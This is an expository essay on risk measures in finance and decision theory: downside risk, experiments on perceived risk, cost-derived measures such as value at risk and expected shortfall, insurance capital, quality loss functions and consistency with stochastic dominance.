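Suppose a person will have either 100 or 200, with equal chances, and must also accept a coin toss for plus or minus 20 in one of the two cases. The mean is 150 and the variance is 2,700 whichever case includes the toss. Moving the toss from the 200 case to the 100 case increases downside risk. With logarithmic utility, the toss lowers expected utility about four times as much at 100 as at 200.

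Menezes and co-authors showed that people dislike every change of this kind exactly when their utility function has a positive third derivative. If such a person is risk-averse, their utility curve straightens as wealth rises, so a given risk harms them less when they are richer. Economists commonly assume that people become more willing to stake a fixed sum as they grow richer, which implies a positive third derivative.

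Going from A to B is an increase in downside risk. The two have the same mean and variance, and B's expected squared shortfall is at least as large as A's at every possible target:

| Target | Squared shortfall of A | Squared shortfall of B |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0 | 160 |
| 0 | 90 | 810 |
| 20 | 810 | 1,300 |
| 50 | 3,240 | 3,400 |
| 90 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

Write S_A(t) and S_B(t) for the two columns. Because the means and variances are equal, repeated integration by parts reduces the difference in expected utility to a single term:

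E[U(A)] − E[U(B)] = ½ × the integral of U‴(t) × (S_B(t) − S_A(t)) over all t

S_B is never below S_A, so a positive U‴ makes the expression positive. Everyone whose utility function has a positive third derivative therefore prefers A, however risk-averse they are otherwise. For two-outcome gambles like these, comparing skewness is enough. *Skewness Preference, Risk Taking and Expected Utility Maximisation* shows that any two such gambles are comparable in this respect, so choices among them depend only on mean, variance and skewness. With more outcomes, one prospect can have lower skewness than another without having more downside risk in this sense.

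Squaring the shortfall matters here. With a target of 20, someone who uses α = 1 prefers B, as the first section showed. Someone who uses α = 1.2 also prefers B, since the risk is then about 53 for A and 42 for B. In Fishburn's model, a person consistently dislikes increases in downside risk only if α is at least 2. For exponents between 1 and 2, the third derivative of the utility function is negative below the target.

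This is a stronger argument for downside measures than the appeal to ordinary usage, but it supports less than many users of those measures claim. A positive third derivative implies that a given spread does more harm among low outcomes than among high ones, but it can still do harm among high ones. For example, someone with logarithmic utility, which has a positive third derivative, would still pay to avoid the coin toss at 200.

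The popular argument from loss aversion also fails to show that only shortfalls should count. Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which means that utility is steeper at a loss than at a gain of the same size. Chow (2025), in *Risk Measures and Portfolio Choices for Gain-Loss Dependent Objectives*, points out that any concave utility function meets this condition, and a person with a concave function dislikes variation among gains too. Fishburn's utility function with α = 1 or 2 is therefore only one of many forms that loss aversion can take.

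### What people rate as risky

In *Lower Partial Moments as Measures of Perceived Risk*, Unser (1998) asked 199 business students in Bamberg to rate the risk of eight imaginary stocks from 0 to 100. The students saw each stock's prices over 52 weeks and had to imagine buying at the start and selling at a random date. Every stock started at 100, and its prices had a variance of about 390. The average price was about 100 for four stocks and 120 for the others, and the price distributions were normal, uniform, or skewed in either direction.

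The most telling result came from two stocks with an average price of about 100. Stock 5 was negatively skewed and fell as low as 60, but was below 100 in only 16 weeks, according to the prices in the paper's appendix. Stock 7 was positively skewed and never fell below 63, but was below 100 in 32 weeks. Stock 5 is the riskier stock when measured by semivariance about the mean. Students who saw histograms gave it an average rating of 35, compared with 67 for Stock 7.

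Across all eight stocks, the probability of ending below the starting price had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.26, which accounts for only about 7% of the differences between individual ratings. The correlation was 0.17 for the average shortfall below 100 and 0.11 for the squared shortfall. For semivariance about the mean it was −0.22, so students tended to rate stocks with more semivariance as safer. Unser concludes that people do not perceive risk as variance. The experiment shows that something else affects their ratings, but it could hardly show that variance doesn't, because all the stocks had nearly the same variance.

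In *What Drives Risk Perception?* (2020), Holzmeister, Huber and colleagues did vary the variance, and they tested far more people: 2,213 finance professionals and 4,559 laypeople in nine countries. Each participant saw histograms of nine sets of yearly returns, all with a mean of 6%. The standard deviation was 16% or 32%, and the researchers separately changed the skewness and the heaviness of the tails. Participants rated each investment's risk from 1 to 7 and also rated their willingness to invest in it.

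Doubling the standard deviation had no detectable effect on perceived risk, even among professionals. Positive skewness raised the professionals' average risk rating by 0.42 points and negative skewness lowered it by 0.26, the opposite of what we would expect if they were averse to downside risk. The likely reason is that, with the mean held fixed, a positively skewed investment usually loses money more often and makes up for it with a few large gains. When the tails were heavy, which makes losses less frequent in these distributions, skewness no longer affected perceived risk.

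The probability of loss explained 84.8% of the variation in the professionals' average ratings and 78.7% in the laypeople's. These high figures come from an exploratory comparison of nine risk measures on only nine averages, and individuals differed much more. But the pattern was nearly the same in every country and every kind of finance job. Zeisberger (2022) also found in *Do people care about loss probabilities?* that people pay special attention to the chance of losing in single choices, repeated choices and investment tasks.

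Semivariance did better in a survey of actual choices. Veld and Veld-Merkoulova (2006), in *The Risk Preferences of Individual Investors*, put questions to 2,226 members of a Dutch consumer panel. Each question offered two ways of investing 1,000 euros with almost the same expected payment. One option was safer by a single risk measure and the other was safer by three. In the first question, for instance, the choice was between these funds:

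- Fund A pays 200 euros with probability 10% and 1,200 euros with probability 90%.
- Fund B pays 920 euros with probability 40% and 1,220 euros with probability 60%.

Fund A has a lower probability of loss than Fund B, but Fund B has lower variance, semivariance and expected loss. Most investors did not follow one measure throughout. Among those who did, 48% chose according to semivariance, 20% according to the probability of loss, 18% according to variance and 14% according to expected loss. People who held stocks favoured semivariance, while those who held bonds favoured the probability of loss.

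The sizes of the losses may explain part of the disagreement with the other studies. In the first question, a respondent who chose by the probability of loss had to accept a 10% chance of losing four fifths of the money, whereas none of Unser's stocks lost more than 40%. People may attend to how often they lose until a loss is large enough to alarm them.

### Managers below the target

An experiment with managers supports that guess. Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, measured Fishburn's exponent for 224 managers from the United States, Canada, West Germany and the Netherlands. A computer first offered each manager a choice like the one described earlier, between a certain loss of 10 dollars and an even chance of losing 20 or nothing. A manager who took the gamble then faced worse versions of it, in which the loss of 20 was more likely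 and a gain kept the mean at −10. If p is the probability of losing 20 at which the manager finds the two options equally good, then 10^α = p × 20^α, so:

α = log(1/p) / log 2

For example, a manager who is indifferent at p = 0.71 has an exponent of about 0.5. The program gave those who refused the first gamble a similar series of choices between two gambles.

Of the 224 managers, 158 (71%) had an average exponent below 1, so they sought risk below the target. Half the managers were below 0.5, so the size of a loss mattered little to them compared with its probability. Only 33 had an exponent of 2 or more, the level needed for a consistent dislike of increasing downside risk. The proportions did not differ significantly between managers who imagined investing their own money and those who imagined investing their company's, even though some of the company losses were in the millions.

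For 75 of the managers, the researchers added choices in which a loss of 20 million dollars might bankrupt the firm. The exponent rose for 59 of them, meaning that they became more cautious. The paper's abstract reports that 64% switched to risk aversion, but 64% (48 managers) is the share who were risk-averse when facing ruin, and 34 of the 75 had been risk-averse already. According to the figures in the text, about 21 managers switched from seeking risk to avoiding it, and 7 switched the other way.

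Fishburn's model also assumes that people are risk-neutral above the target, but the evidence is against this. *Two-Piece von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (Fishburn and Kochenberger, 1978) collected 30 utility functions that earlier researchers had elicited from business executives, oil drillers, farmers and others. Most of the functions were risk-seeking below the target and risk-averse above it. Risk aversion on both sides, the usual assumption in economics, was the least common combination. Utility was generally steeper below the target than above it, with a median slope ratio of about 4.8.

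### From perception to advice

The experiments give several reasons to doubt that people should minimise the probability of loss, even if most of them judge risk by it. In the survey by Holzmeister and colleagues, doubling the standard deviation did not raise perceived risk, but it lowered professionals' willingness to invest by about a third of a point. So the participants cared about something they did not call risk, and a study of how people use the word can't identify everything that should count in their decisions.

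The ratings also depended on the display. Unser's Stock 5 scored 35 when students saw a histogram and 51 when they saw a chart of the same prices. A good decision rule should give the same answer for both. Students also tended to rate stocks as less risky when they rose further above the starting price. Such gains increase variance and don't affect shortfall measures, so neither measure matches the students' ratings.

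Researchers have drawn opposite practical conclusions from results like these. Laughhunn and colleagues argue that a model meant to help managers should reflect their preferences, because firms otherwise won't use it. Unser suggests that, if expected utility is the standard of rational behaviour, managers may need training to recognise risk in a way that leads to good decisions. Laughhunn and colleagues' position is reasonable when managers have stable preferences that they would stand by. It is much weaker when a manager facing a loss gambles to break even, particularly if the loss falls on shareholders or creditors.

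The evidence on perceived risk is better used to explain investments to people. When Holzmeister and colleagues wrote, the standard European information sheet for funds placed each fund in one of seven categories according to its volatility. They propose a label, like the nutrition label on food, that would also give the skewness and the probability of loss. A reader who will think about the chance of losing money anyway is better off with the correct figure. But the label should not give that figure alone, because a fund that loses rarely but disastrously, like gamble B, would look very safe.

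### Choosing the target

Critics of downside measures object that the target is arbitrary. Roman and Mitra (2008), in *Portfolio Selection Models*, list a minimum acceptable return, the prospect's own mean and a market index as possible targets, and other writers add the riskless interest rate or an institution's debts to its clients. Investors are also inconsistent about which benchmark they use. When Veld and Veld-Merkoulova asked investors for their most important benchmark, 59% named the original investment and only 7% the market return, but their choices between funds implied the original investment for 29% and the market return for 40%. When the researchers multiplied the amounts by 20, the implied shares were 33% and 32%.

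Those choices are hard to interpret because the funds had the same expected return as the market, so people would have given the same answers whether they compared each payment with the fund's own mean or with the market. But the gap between what investors say and what they choose is a practical problem for an adviser who wants to set a target by asking the client.

The choice of target can change the ranking even when the user squares the shortfalls. Gamble C is an even chance of gaining or losing 20. With a target of 0, its expected squared shortfall is 200, against 90 for A, so C is riskier. With a target of 50, the figures are 2,900 for C and 3,240 for A, so A is riskier. The order changes at a target of about 19. No target reverses the order of A and B. A user who is unsure about the target can therefore compute the measure over a range of plausible targets, and needs to choose one only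 if the ranking changes within that range.

Using variance also involves choosing a reference point. If the target t lies above every possible outcome, every outcome is a shortfall, and the expected squared shortfall equals the variance plus (t − μ)², where μ is the mean. For prospects with equal means, ranking by variance is therefore the same as ranking by expected squared shortfall from a target that none of them can reach. That is a strange target for most investors. A pension fund that owes its members a fixed sum has a much better one, and so does a household that must pay a known bill. The objection that the target is arbitrary is strongest when no such obligation exists and the analyst picks a round number.

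### Gambling with the surplus

The other main objection is that Fishburn's utility function is a straight line above the target, so an investor with that function does not care how gains are distributed as long as their mean stays the same. Suppose gamble A's prize of 90 at probability 0.1 becomes a prize of 900 at probability 0.01, with no gain or loss in the remaining 9% of cases. The mean is still 0 and the only loss is still 10 with probability 0.9, so with a target of 0 the risk is unchanged for every exponent. The variance, however, rises from 900 to 8,190. For a person with a wealth of 100 and logarithmic utility, the original gamble is as bad as a certain loss of 3.0, and the new one is as bad as a certain loss of 6.9.

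Berkelaar and Kouwenberg (2000), in *Dynamic Asset Allocation and Downside-Risk Aversion*, worked out what such an investor would do in a market that allows continuous trading. Their problem at first had no solution, because some payoffs in good markets cost very little compared with their expected value, and an investor who is neutral to risk above the target always wants more of them. To solve it, they had to assume a level of wealth beyond which more money adds no utility.

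With an exponent of 1 or less, the investor ends with one of three amounts: the maximum in good markets, exactly the target in middling ones, and nothing in bad ones. This is equivalent to buying two binary options, contracts that pay a fixed sum if a given portfolio ends above a set level. With an exponent above 1, the investor accepts small shortfalls in middling markets and behaves more prudently.

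As wealth increases, the share held in stocks first falls and then rises. Rich investors buy more stocks because they are risk-neutral above the target. Poor investors also buy more. If the exponent is below 1, they do so to get back to the target. If it is 2, they do so because their risk aversion relative to wealth falls as wealth falls. Investors also hold more stocks as the end of the investment period approaches, contrary to the usual advice. Most strangely, investors who minimise the probability of loss or the expected loss buy more stocks when returns have a longer tail of losses.

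Berkelaar and Kouwenberg note that these strategies do minimise the downside measure, but they doubt that practitioners know the strategies also involve gambling. They also cite a 1997 study by Dert and Oldenkamp, who maximised expected return subject to a guaranteed minimum and named the resulting behaviour the casino effect.

How far this matters depends on the exponent and on what the investor can buy. Suppose the target is the return on a riskless asset, and the investor can hold any number of units s of a risky asset whose return above the riskless one is Z. Then the investor maximises:

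s × E[Z] − λ × s^α × E[(max(−Z, 0))^α]

If E[Z] is positive and α = 1, the gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to s, so the investor holds either nothing or as much as possible. If α is below 1, the gain eventually outgrows the penalty, and only a borrowing limit caps the holding. If α = 2, the penalty grows with the square of the holding, so the best holding is finite. For a coin toss that wins 12 or loses 10, with λ = 0.01, the best holding is exactly one unit.

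Semivariance restrains an investor who can only buy or sell ordinary assets, because larger possible gains come with larger possible losses. It stops doing so once options or frequent trading let the investor buy gains separately from the losses. Berkelaar and Kouwenberg expect limits on short selling to rule out the most extreme positions but not to change the general character of the strategy.

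The obvious fix is to make utility concave above the target as well, as it was for most of the people whose utility functions Fishburn and Kochenberger examined. An investor with such a function turns down fair gambles with the surplus. But spread among gains then counts against an investment, so the measure is no longer a pure downside measure. It is closer to the weighted measures that Pedersen and Satchell describe, which count deviations in both directions and give more weight to the unfavourable ones.

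## The case for deriving the measure from the costs of the decision

A third view is that when a measure weights losses more heavily than gains, the weights should come from the decision at hand. The decision maker first writes down the cost of being wrong by a given amount in each direction, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. The risk measure follows from this calculation. On this view, neither general nor downside measures are inherently right, because the same prospect can be dangerous for one decision and nearly harmless for another.

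### Preparing for an uncertain loss

Suppose someone must set aside an amount c to cover an uncertain loss X. (In this section, a negative X is a gain.) They will have set aside too little if X turns out larger than c, and too much if it turns out smaller.

If a miss costs its own square, the expected cost splits into two parts, where μ is the mean of X:

E[(X − c)²] = variance + (μ − c)²

The choice of c affects only the last term, which is zero at c = μ. So the mean is the best amount to prepare for, and the variance is the cost that remains. This justifies variance without any assumption about how people feel about gains. The argument does assume that misses of equal size in either direction are equally harmful, and that a miss twice as large does four times the harm.

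Now suppose each unit short costs a and each unit too many costs b. Raising c slightly saves a per unit whenever the loss exceeds c, and costs b per unit otherwise. For a loss that varies continuously, the two effects balance when:

P(X > c) = b / (a + b)

With equal costs, the best c is the median. If being short costs four times as much, the best c is the 80th percentile, which is the value at risk (VaR) for p = 20%. The cost that remains also has a simple form:

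Remaining cost = b × (ES − μ)

ES is the expected shortfall for the worst fraction b/(a + b) of cases. So VaR is the amount to prepare, and ES determines how much the uncertainty costs after the best preparation.

The table applies several costs to gamble A (a 10% chance of gaining 90, otherwise a loss of 10) and its mirror image, gamble B.

| Cost of a miss | Best c for A | Best c for B | Remaining cost for A | Remaining cost for B |
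|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its square | 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 1 per unit either way | 10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 per unit short, 1 per unit over | 10 | −10 | 10 | 40 |
| 1 per unit short, 4 per unit over | 10 | −10 | 40 | 10 |
| Its square, times 4 if short | 7.3 | 20.8 | 973 | 2,769 |

When over-preparing is the more expensive mistake, A is the riskier gamble, because its rare prize leaves the holder with 100 more than they planned for. A shop that orders fresh fish is in this position if an unsold fish costs it more than a missed sale. *Weighted Generalized Risk Measure and Risk Quadrangle* (2026) favours uneven measures on the ground that downside risk is more annoying than upside risk. That is usually true of money, but the shop's uneven measure gives more weight to upside risk.

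Embrechts, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes risk, elicitability, and the Expected Shortfall*, call the best c under uneven squared costs an expectile and the remaining cost a variantile. Like the weighted measures around the mean, the variantile counts deviations in both directions, but its reference point shifts from the mean towards the side where misses cost more.

The calculation works only if setting aside too much and setting aside too little both have a cost. If setting aside too much were free, everyone would prepare for the worst case and incur no cost. Expected shortfall counts as a downside measure, but here it comes from a problem in which both errors are harmful.

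### The best choice and the remaining cost

The amount to prepare is different from the cost that remains, and the difference matters for forecasting. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if it is the best c for some cost of misses. A bank can then compare forecasters by their average cost, because an honest forecast has the lowest expected cost. VaR is elicitable, but *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) reports proofs that ES and variance are not, so no single cost of misses makes either of them the best c. For ES, it suggests a two-step procedure of estimating VaR first and then the average loss beyond it.

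The remaining cost can also be used to value information. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone faces A or B, and each unit short costs 4 while each unit over costs 1. The remaining cost is 30 if they must choose c before the toss and averages 25 if they can choose afterwards, so learning the result first is worth 5 to them. When a measure is built as a minimised expected cost, uncertainty about which prospect one faces can never lower the measured risk. Embrechts and colleagues count this among the advantages of such measures.

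Rockafellar and Uryasev (2011), in *The Fundamental Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization and Statistical Estimation*, organise such results into a scheme with four corners. "Error" is the cost of missing zero, and "deviation" is the error that remains after subtracting the best c from X. Adding the mean to error gives "regret", and adding it to deviation gives "risk". The scheme then links regret and risk directly:

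Risk of X = the minimum over c of { c + regret of (X − c) }

Here c is a loss that someone accepts for certain, and X − c is the uncertain remainder. Regret is the compensation that would be adequate for taking on that remainder. For expected shortfall the formula becomes:

ES = the minimum over c of { c + E[max(X − c, 0)] / p }

When c equals VaR, the expression in braces is the sum used earlier to get ES from VaR. The minimisation also finds VaR, so there is no need to calculate it first. Rockafellar and Uryasev published this formula in 2000 as a computing method. They later learned that statisticians already knew which c gives the minimum from their work on quantile regression, which fits a chosen percentile instead of an average, but had paid no attention to the minimum value.

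A firm that will judge its plans by expected shortfall may do badly if it forecasts costs by ordinary least squares, because least squares penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. Rockafellar and Uryasev argue that forecasters may need to choose which error to minimise based on the risk measure.

However, the best c alone does not determine the measure. *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization* (Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues, 2026) gives two versions of the scheme in which the best c is the mean. The remaining cost is a multiple of the standard deviation in one version and half the mean absolute deviation in the other. So knowing that a firm always prepares for the average loss isn't enough to tell which of these measures suits it.

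Embrechts and colleagues consider measures defined as a minimum expected cost, where adding a constant to X adds the same constant to the best c. They also require that a loss that is never smaller than another never has lower risk, that adding a fixed loss raises the risk by that amount, that doubling every loss doubles the risk, and that the risk of two losses combined never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Only expected shortfall, the mean, and weighted averages of the two meet all these requirements.

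### How much capital to hold

Goovaerts and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an insurer that will face a loss X at the end of the year. The insurer borrows capital K at interest i, and the capital grows to K(1 + r) by the time claims fall due. The insurer wants to minimise the expected unpaid loss plus the interest:

Total cost = E[max(X − K(1 + r), 0)] + iK

One more unit of year-end capital costs i/(1 + r). It saves one unit whenever the loss exceeds the capital. The insurer should therefore add capital until:

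P(X > K(1 + r)) = i/(1 + r)

If i/(1 + r) is 0.1, the best year-end capital is the 90th percentile of the loss. For example, suppose the loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100:

| Year-end capital | Expected unpaid loss | Cost of capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Goovaerts and colleagues stress that the percentile is the capital at which the total cost is lowest, not the risk measure itself. By the formula for ES, that lowest cost is one tenth of the expected shortfall over the worst 10% of cases, or 0.1 × 95 = 9.5. Embrechts and colleagues go further and doubt that the best c has a clear financial meaning as a required reserve. Their doubt is reasonable when a regulator picks a percentile without calculating the costs, but in this example the best c is the amount the insurer should hold.

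With capital at the 90th percentile, the insurer would be unable to pay in one year out of ten, which few policyholders would accept. Goovaerts and colleagues therefore also consider a function g that inflates small probabilities before the insurer adds up the unpaid losses. If g turns a probability of 1% into 10%, as a square root does, the best capital rises to the 99th percentile. The insurer would reach the same percentile without g if each unpaid unit cost 10 instead of 1, perhaps because bankruptcy harms policyholders and destroys the business. But the example doesn't derive the extra weight from any actual harm, so the 99th percentile rests on a judgement about how much large losses should count.

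In another of their examples, an insurer can buy stop-loss reinsurance, which pays whatever part of the loss exceeds an amount u. Suppose the reinsurer charges 20% more than the expected payment and shareholders require a 6% return on the capital u. The insurer should then set u at the 95th percentile of the loss, so that the probability of a larger loss is 0.06/1.2 = 5%. This example relies less on judgement because the insurer can look up or negotiate both costs.

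A group that must divide a fixed amount of capital among subsidiaries can use the same method. Moving a unit of capital from one subsidiary to another that is more likely to run out reduces the group's total expected unpaid losses. That total is therefore lowest when every subsidiary has the same probability of running out, however different their businesses are. Goovaerts and colleagues prefer such one-sided costs to squared ones for capital, because squaring would penalise unused capital as heavily as an equal deficit.

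### When too much and too little both do harm

Manufacturing gives the plainest case for counting both directions. A shaft that is too thick will not fit its bearing, and one that is too thin will rattle. The Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi proposed three loss functions for a measured quality y, with a constant k that converts them into money:

- If the best value is a target T, the loss is k(y − T)².
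- If smaller is better, as with impurities, the loss is ky².
- If larger is better, as with the strength of a joint, the loss is k/y².

*A new approach for an unitary risk theory* (Popoviciu and Baicu, 2013) lists both semivariance and the expected loss for a target T, k × (variance + (mean − T)²), as measures of risk. Suppose a shaft should be 20 mm thick and correcting an error of 0.1 mm costs 5 euros, so that k = 5/0.1² = 500. One machine averages 20 mm with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm, so its expected loss is 1.25 euros per shaft. Another averages 20.04 mm with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, so its expected loss is 1.00 euro per shaft. Resetting the second machine to average 20 mm would reduce its expected loss to 0.20 euros.

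Variation can increase the average loss even when only one direction is bad. If half of all joints have a strength of 5 and half have a strength of 15, the average loss is about 2.2 times what it would be if every joint had a strength of 10, because the strong joints do not make up for the weak ones.

The squared loss is still an approximation. A worker can grind down a thick shaft but has to scrap a thin one, so the cheapest setting is slightly above 20 mm. Many inspectors also accept every part within a tolerance, which treats small misses as costing nothing. Rockafellar and Uryasev's original scheme required every miss to cost something, but Grechuk and colleagues relax that requirement to allow a range of misses with no cost.

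Blood glucose is more lopsided. Very low glucose can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness within a short time, while high glucose does much of its damage over years. In 1997 Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia proposed a scale for combining the two dangers. For a reading G in milligrams per decilitre:

f(G) = 1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)

Risk of the reading = 10 × f(G)²

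The risk is zero at a blood glucose reading of about 112.5. A reading of 50 has a risk of 22.5, but a reading of 175, which is equally far from 112.5, has a risk of only 6.8. The low blood glucose index is the average risk over all readings, with the risk set to zero for readings above 112.5. The high index is calculated the same way, except that the risk is set to zero for readings below 112.5.

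A patient whose readings are half 50 and half 175 has a perfect average of 112.5. The low index is 11.3 and the high index is 3.4. Doctors need both figures because more insulin would lower the high readings but make the low ones more dangerous. Each index is one-sided, and their sum is a general measure with uneven weights. Kovatchev and colleagues chose the formula so that 70 and 180, the usual limits of the target range, have equal risk, and so do the extremes of 20 and 600. They did not base the weights on a count of actual injuries.

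A firm that needs a predictable cost has a similar problem, although its costs are easier to state. Suppose it must fix an energy budget for the year. Each euro over budget costs an extra 15 cents in emergency borrowing, and each euro left over costs 5 cents because the firm has postponed something useful. It should budget for the 75th percentile of the bill. If the bill is equally likely to be 80,000, 100,000, 120,000 or 140,000 euros, the mean is 110,000 and the average over the worst quarter is 140,000. The remaining cost is 0.05 × 30,000 = 1,500 euros. So the firm should pay up to 111,500 euros for a fixed-price contract, even though a low bill is good news in itself. (Smooth robot motion is another case in which deviations in both directions can do harm.)

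### Unknown and disputed costs

The method depends on how accurately the costs are estimated. Tsanakas (2007), in *Risk measures and economic capital for (re)insurers*, describes what an insurer would have to include. Holding capital is costly for shareholders, who could have invested the money elsewhere. But it makes default less likely and less severe, which improves the insurer's credit rating and lets it attract more business at higher prices. Tsanakas considers the best level of capital hard to calculate because some of these effects are difficult to quantify, and proposes instead starting from the capital that the insurer actually holds and finding the risk measure that would produce it.

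That reversed calculation can show that a policy is implausible. In the simple capital model, an insurer that holds the 99.5th percentile when capital costs 10% is acting as if each unpaid unit cost 20. Its managers can judge whether 20 is sensible. They cannot use that figure to justify the policy, because they derived it from the policy.

The harm from misestimating a cost depends on how the loss is distributed. Suppose an insurer should hold capital equal to the 90th percentile of the loss but holds the 99th instead. If the loss is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the total cost rises from 9.5 to about 9.9, or 4%. If the loss exceeds any level x above 1 with probability 1/x², the total cost rises from 0.63 to 1.10, or 74%. A rough estimate of the costs is therefore good enough when the largest losses are not much larger than ordinary ones, but with heavy tails, small disagreements about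 costs lead to very different amounts of capital.

People can also disagree about whose costs count. In the capital example, the insurer pays the interest and policyholders suffer the unpaid losses, but the formula weights the two equally. Shareholders who lose nothing further after bankruptcy would prefer the insurer to hold very little capital, while policyholders who ignored the effect on premiums would want it to hold as much as possible. People who argue over which percentile to use may therefore really disagree about who should bear the loss, which can't be settled mathematically.

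Even when everyone accepts the same costs, the best risk measure can depend on which measures are permitted. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2008), in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?*, combine a cost function with a condition that protects the regulator's interests, and find that VaR at a particular confidence level is the most efficient capital rule. If the regulator allows only a certain class of rules under which combining portfolios never raises the total capital requirement, expected shortfall is the most efficient instead.

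### Whether a utility function is enough

A more basic objection is that someone who can state all these costs has nearly stated a utility function, and could maximise expected utility instead. *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis* (Rockafellar, 2018) concludes that risk and utility are compatible. In the quadrangle, an expected regret is an expected utility with the signs reversed, provided that utility measures gains and losses from a benchmark. Stating the cost of each miss is therefore much the same as stating utility near that benchmark.

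Exponential utility shows how close the two can be. With a risk aversion of γ, the best c and the measured risk are the same number:

Risk = (1/γ) × ln E[exp(γX)]

At γ = 0.01 this gives 3.5 for A and 5.9 for B. Tsanakas obtains the same formula by asking what payment would leave someone with exponential utility indifferent to taking on the loss. Such a person would rank A and B the same way using expected utility alone. If they also subtracted a separate penalty for risk, they would count the same harm twice.

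Some familiar measures, such as the standard deviation and half the range between the best and worst outcomes, do not fit this account because, unlike the variance, they are not the minimum of any expected cost. Rockafellar and Uryasev include both by allowing measures of error that are not expected values, such as the largest possible miss. They consider this departure from expected utility necessary to make full use of their scheme. Someone who accepts expected utility as the standard of rational choice would need a separate reason to follow them.

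A derived measure is still useful when decision makers know only part of what matters. An engineer can find out what a badly made shaft costs without knowing the wealth or preferences of the firm's owners, and a treasurer can compare overdraft charges with the cost of idle money. A household choosing investments often has no comparable charge for missing a target. A miss matters mostly because it leaves the household richer or poorer, so to derive a measure the household would have to describe its utility function anyway.

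## Whether a risk measure can penalise a better prospect

Suppose someone can either take 0 for certain or toss a fair coin that pays 0 or 100. The toss cannot leave them worse off, so anyone who likes money should take it. Yet some common ways of combining a mean with a risk measure rank the toss below the certain 0.

The toss, which pays 100 or 0 with equal probability, has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. If a prospect's score is its mean minus a weight times its standard deviation, a certain payoff of 0 scores 0 and the toss scores 50 − 50 × weight, so the toss loses once the weight exceeds 1. Counting only deviations below the mean gives a semideviation of √(0.5 × 50²) ≈ 35.4, which raises that threshold to about 1.41. If shortfall is measured from a fixed target of 0 instead, the toss has none and wins at every weight.

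The problem arises partly because the measure calculates shortfalls from the mean, which rises with the gains. If the prize doubles from 100 to 200, the mean doubles from 50 to 100, so the shortfall at the unchanged outcome of 0 also rises from 50 to 100.

### First- and second-order dominance

Stochastic dominance makes precise the idea that one prospect is better than another. A prospect has first-order dominance over another if, for every level, it is no more likely to end at or below that level. Everyone who prefers more to less weakly prefers the dominant prospect, whatever their attitude to risk. The toss dominates receiving nothing for certain. For example, the toss ends at or below 50 with probability 0.5, compared with probability 1 for receiving nothing.

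Second-order dominance compares average shortfalls instead of probabilities. One prospect dominates another if its average shortfall is no larger for every target. Everyone who prefers more to less and is averse to risk then weakly prefers it. This test also ranks some prospects that differ only in spread. For example, 50 for certain dominates the toss in the second-order sense but not in the first-order sense, because a risk lover might prefer the chance of 100.

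A risk measure is consistent with either kind of dominance if it never gives the dominating prospect a higher risk. Daníelsson and colleagues checked the common measures one by one:

| Measure | Consistent with first-order dominance | Consistent with second-order dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of falling below a target | yes | only for low enough targets |
| Value at risk (VaR) | yes | only far enough into the tail |
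| Average shortfall below a target | yes | yes |
| Average squared shortfall below a target | yes | yes |
| Expected shortfall (ES) | yes | yes |
| Omega | yes | only for targets up to the mean |
| Tail conditional expectation | no | no |
| Standard deviation | no | if the means are equal |
| Interquartile range | no | only under further conditions |

A risk measure based on shortfalls below a fixed target doesn't penalise a better prospect. A better outcome never increases the shortfall, so minus the shortfall works like the utility function of someone who prefers more to less. If the shortfall is raised to a power of 1 or more, that person is also averse to risk. If everyone with these preferences favours one prospect over another, so does this person, and the measure can't rate the favoured prospect as riskier.

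VaR passes the second-order test only at some probability levels. Gamble B from the first section loses 90 with probability 0.1 and gains 10 otherwise, so its mean is 0 and no risk-averse person prefers it to not gambling. At the 5% level, B correctly has a higher VaR than not gambling, but from 10% upwards VaR leaves out the large loss and B looks safer. The ranking reverses at the probability where the two distribution functions first cross, which is 10% here.

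The interquartile range can fail more badly. Suppose one prospect gains or loses 10 with equal probability, while another gains 1,000 with probability 0.1, loses 1,000 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing. Every risk-averse person prefers the first, but its interquartile range is 20 and the second's is 0.

Daníelsson and colleagues at first listed Omega as consistent with second-order dominance at every target. They noted in their 2008 revision that the ranking of two prospects with the same mean reverses when the target exceeds that mean. With a target of 10, an even chance of gaining or losing 20 has an average shortfall of 15 and an average excess of 5, so its Omega, the shortfall divided by the excess, is 3. A certain payoff of zero has a shortfall of 10 and no excess, so its Omega is infinite, although it is the safer prospect.

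### Why tail conditional expectation fails

The tail conditional expectation averages all outcomes at or below the VaR outcome. It fails when a single outcome has a sizeable probability, as happens with loans that may default, with options, and with models that let prices move only in steps. Daníelsson and colleagues prove this with prospects that have three possible outcomes. With convenient numbers, the example looks like this:

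| Outcome | Probability under Y | Probability under X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.8 |

X is Y with most of the 50s raised to 100, so X has first-order dominance over Y. At the 15% level, the VaR outcome is 50 for both. The tail conditional expectation averages all outcomes at or below 50, which include all of Y but only a fifth of X. This average is 45 for Y and 25 for X, so X looks riskier because it has fewer 50s to offset the zeros.

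Expected shortfall averages the outcomes over exactly the worst 15% of the probability. For both prospects, that covers the whole 10% chance of 0 and a 5% chance of 50, so the average is 16.7. The measure correctly shows a tie, because X is no worse in its worst 15% of cases.

### One level or every level

The converse of some of these results also holds. If one prospect's VaR is no higher than another's at every probability level, it first-order dominates the other. If its expected shortfall is no higher at every level, it second-order dominates the other. Daníelsson and colleagues point out that this matters to a risk manager who chooses on behalf of owners with different preferences. Comparing expected shortfall at every level can show that all risk-averse owners would agree with a choice, whereas comparing it only at 97.5% cannot.

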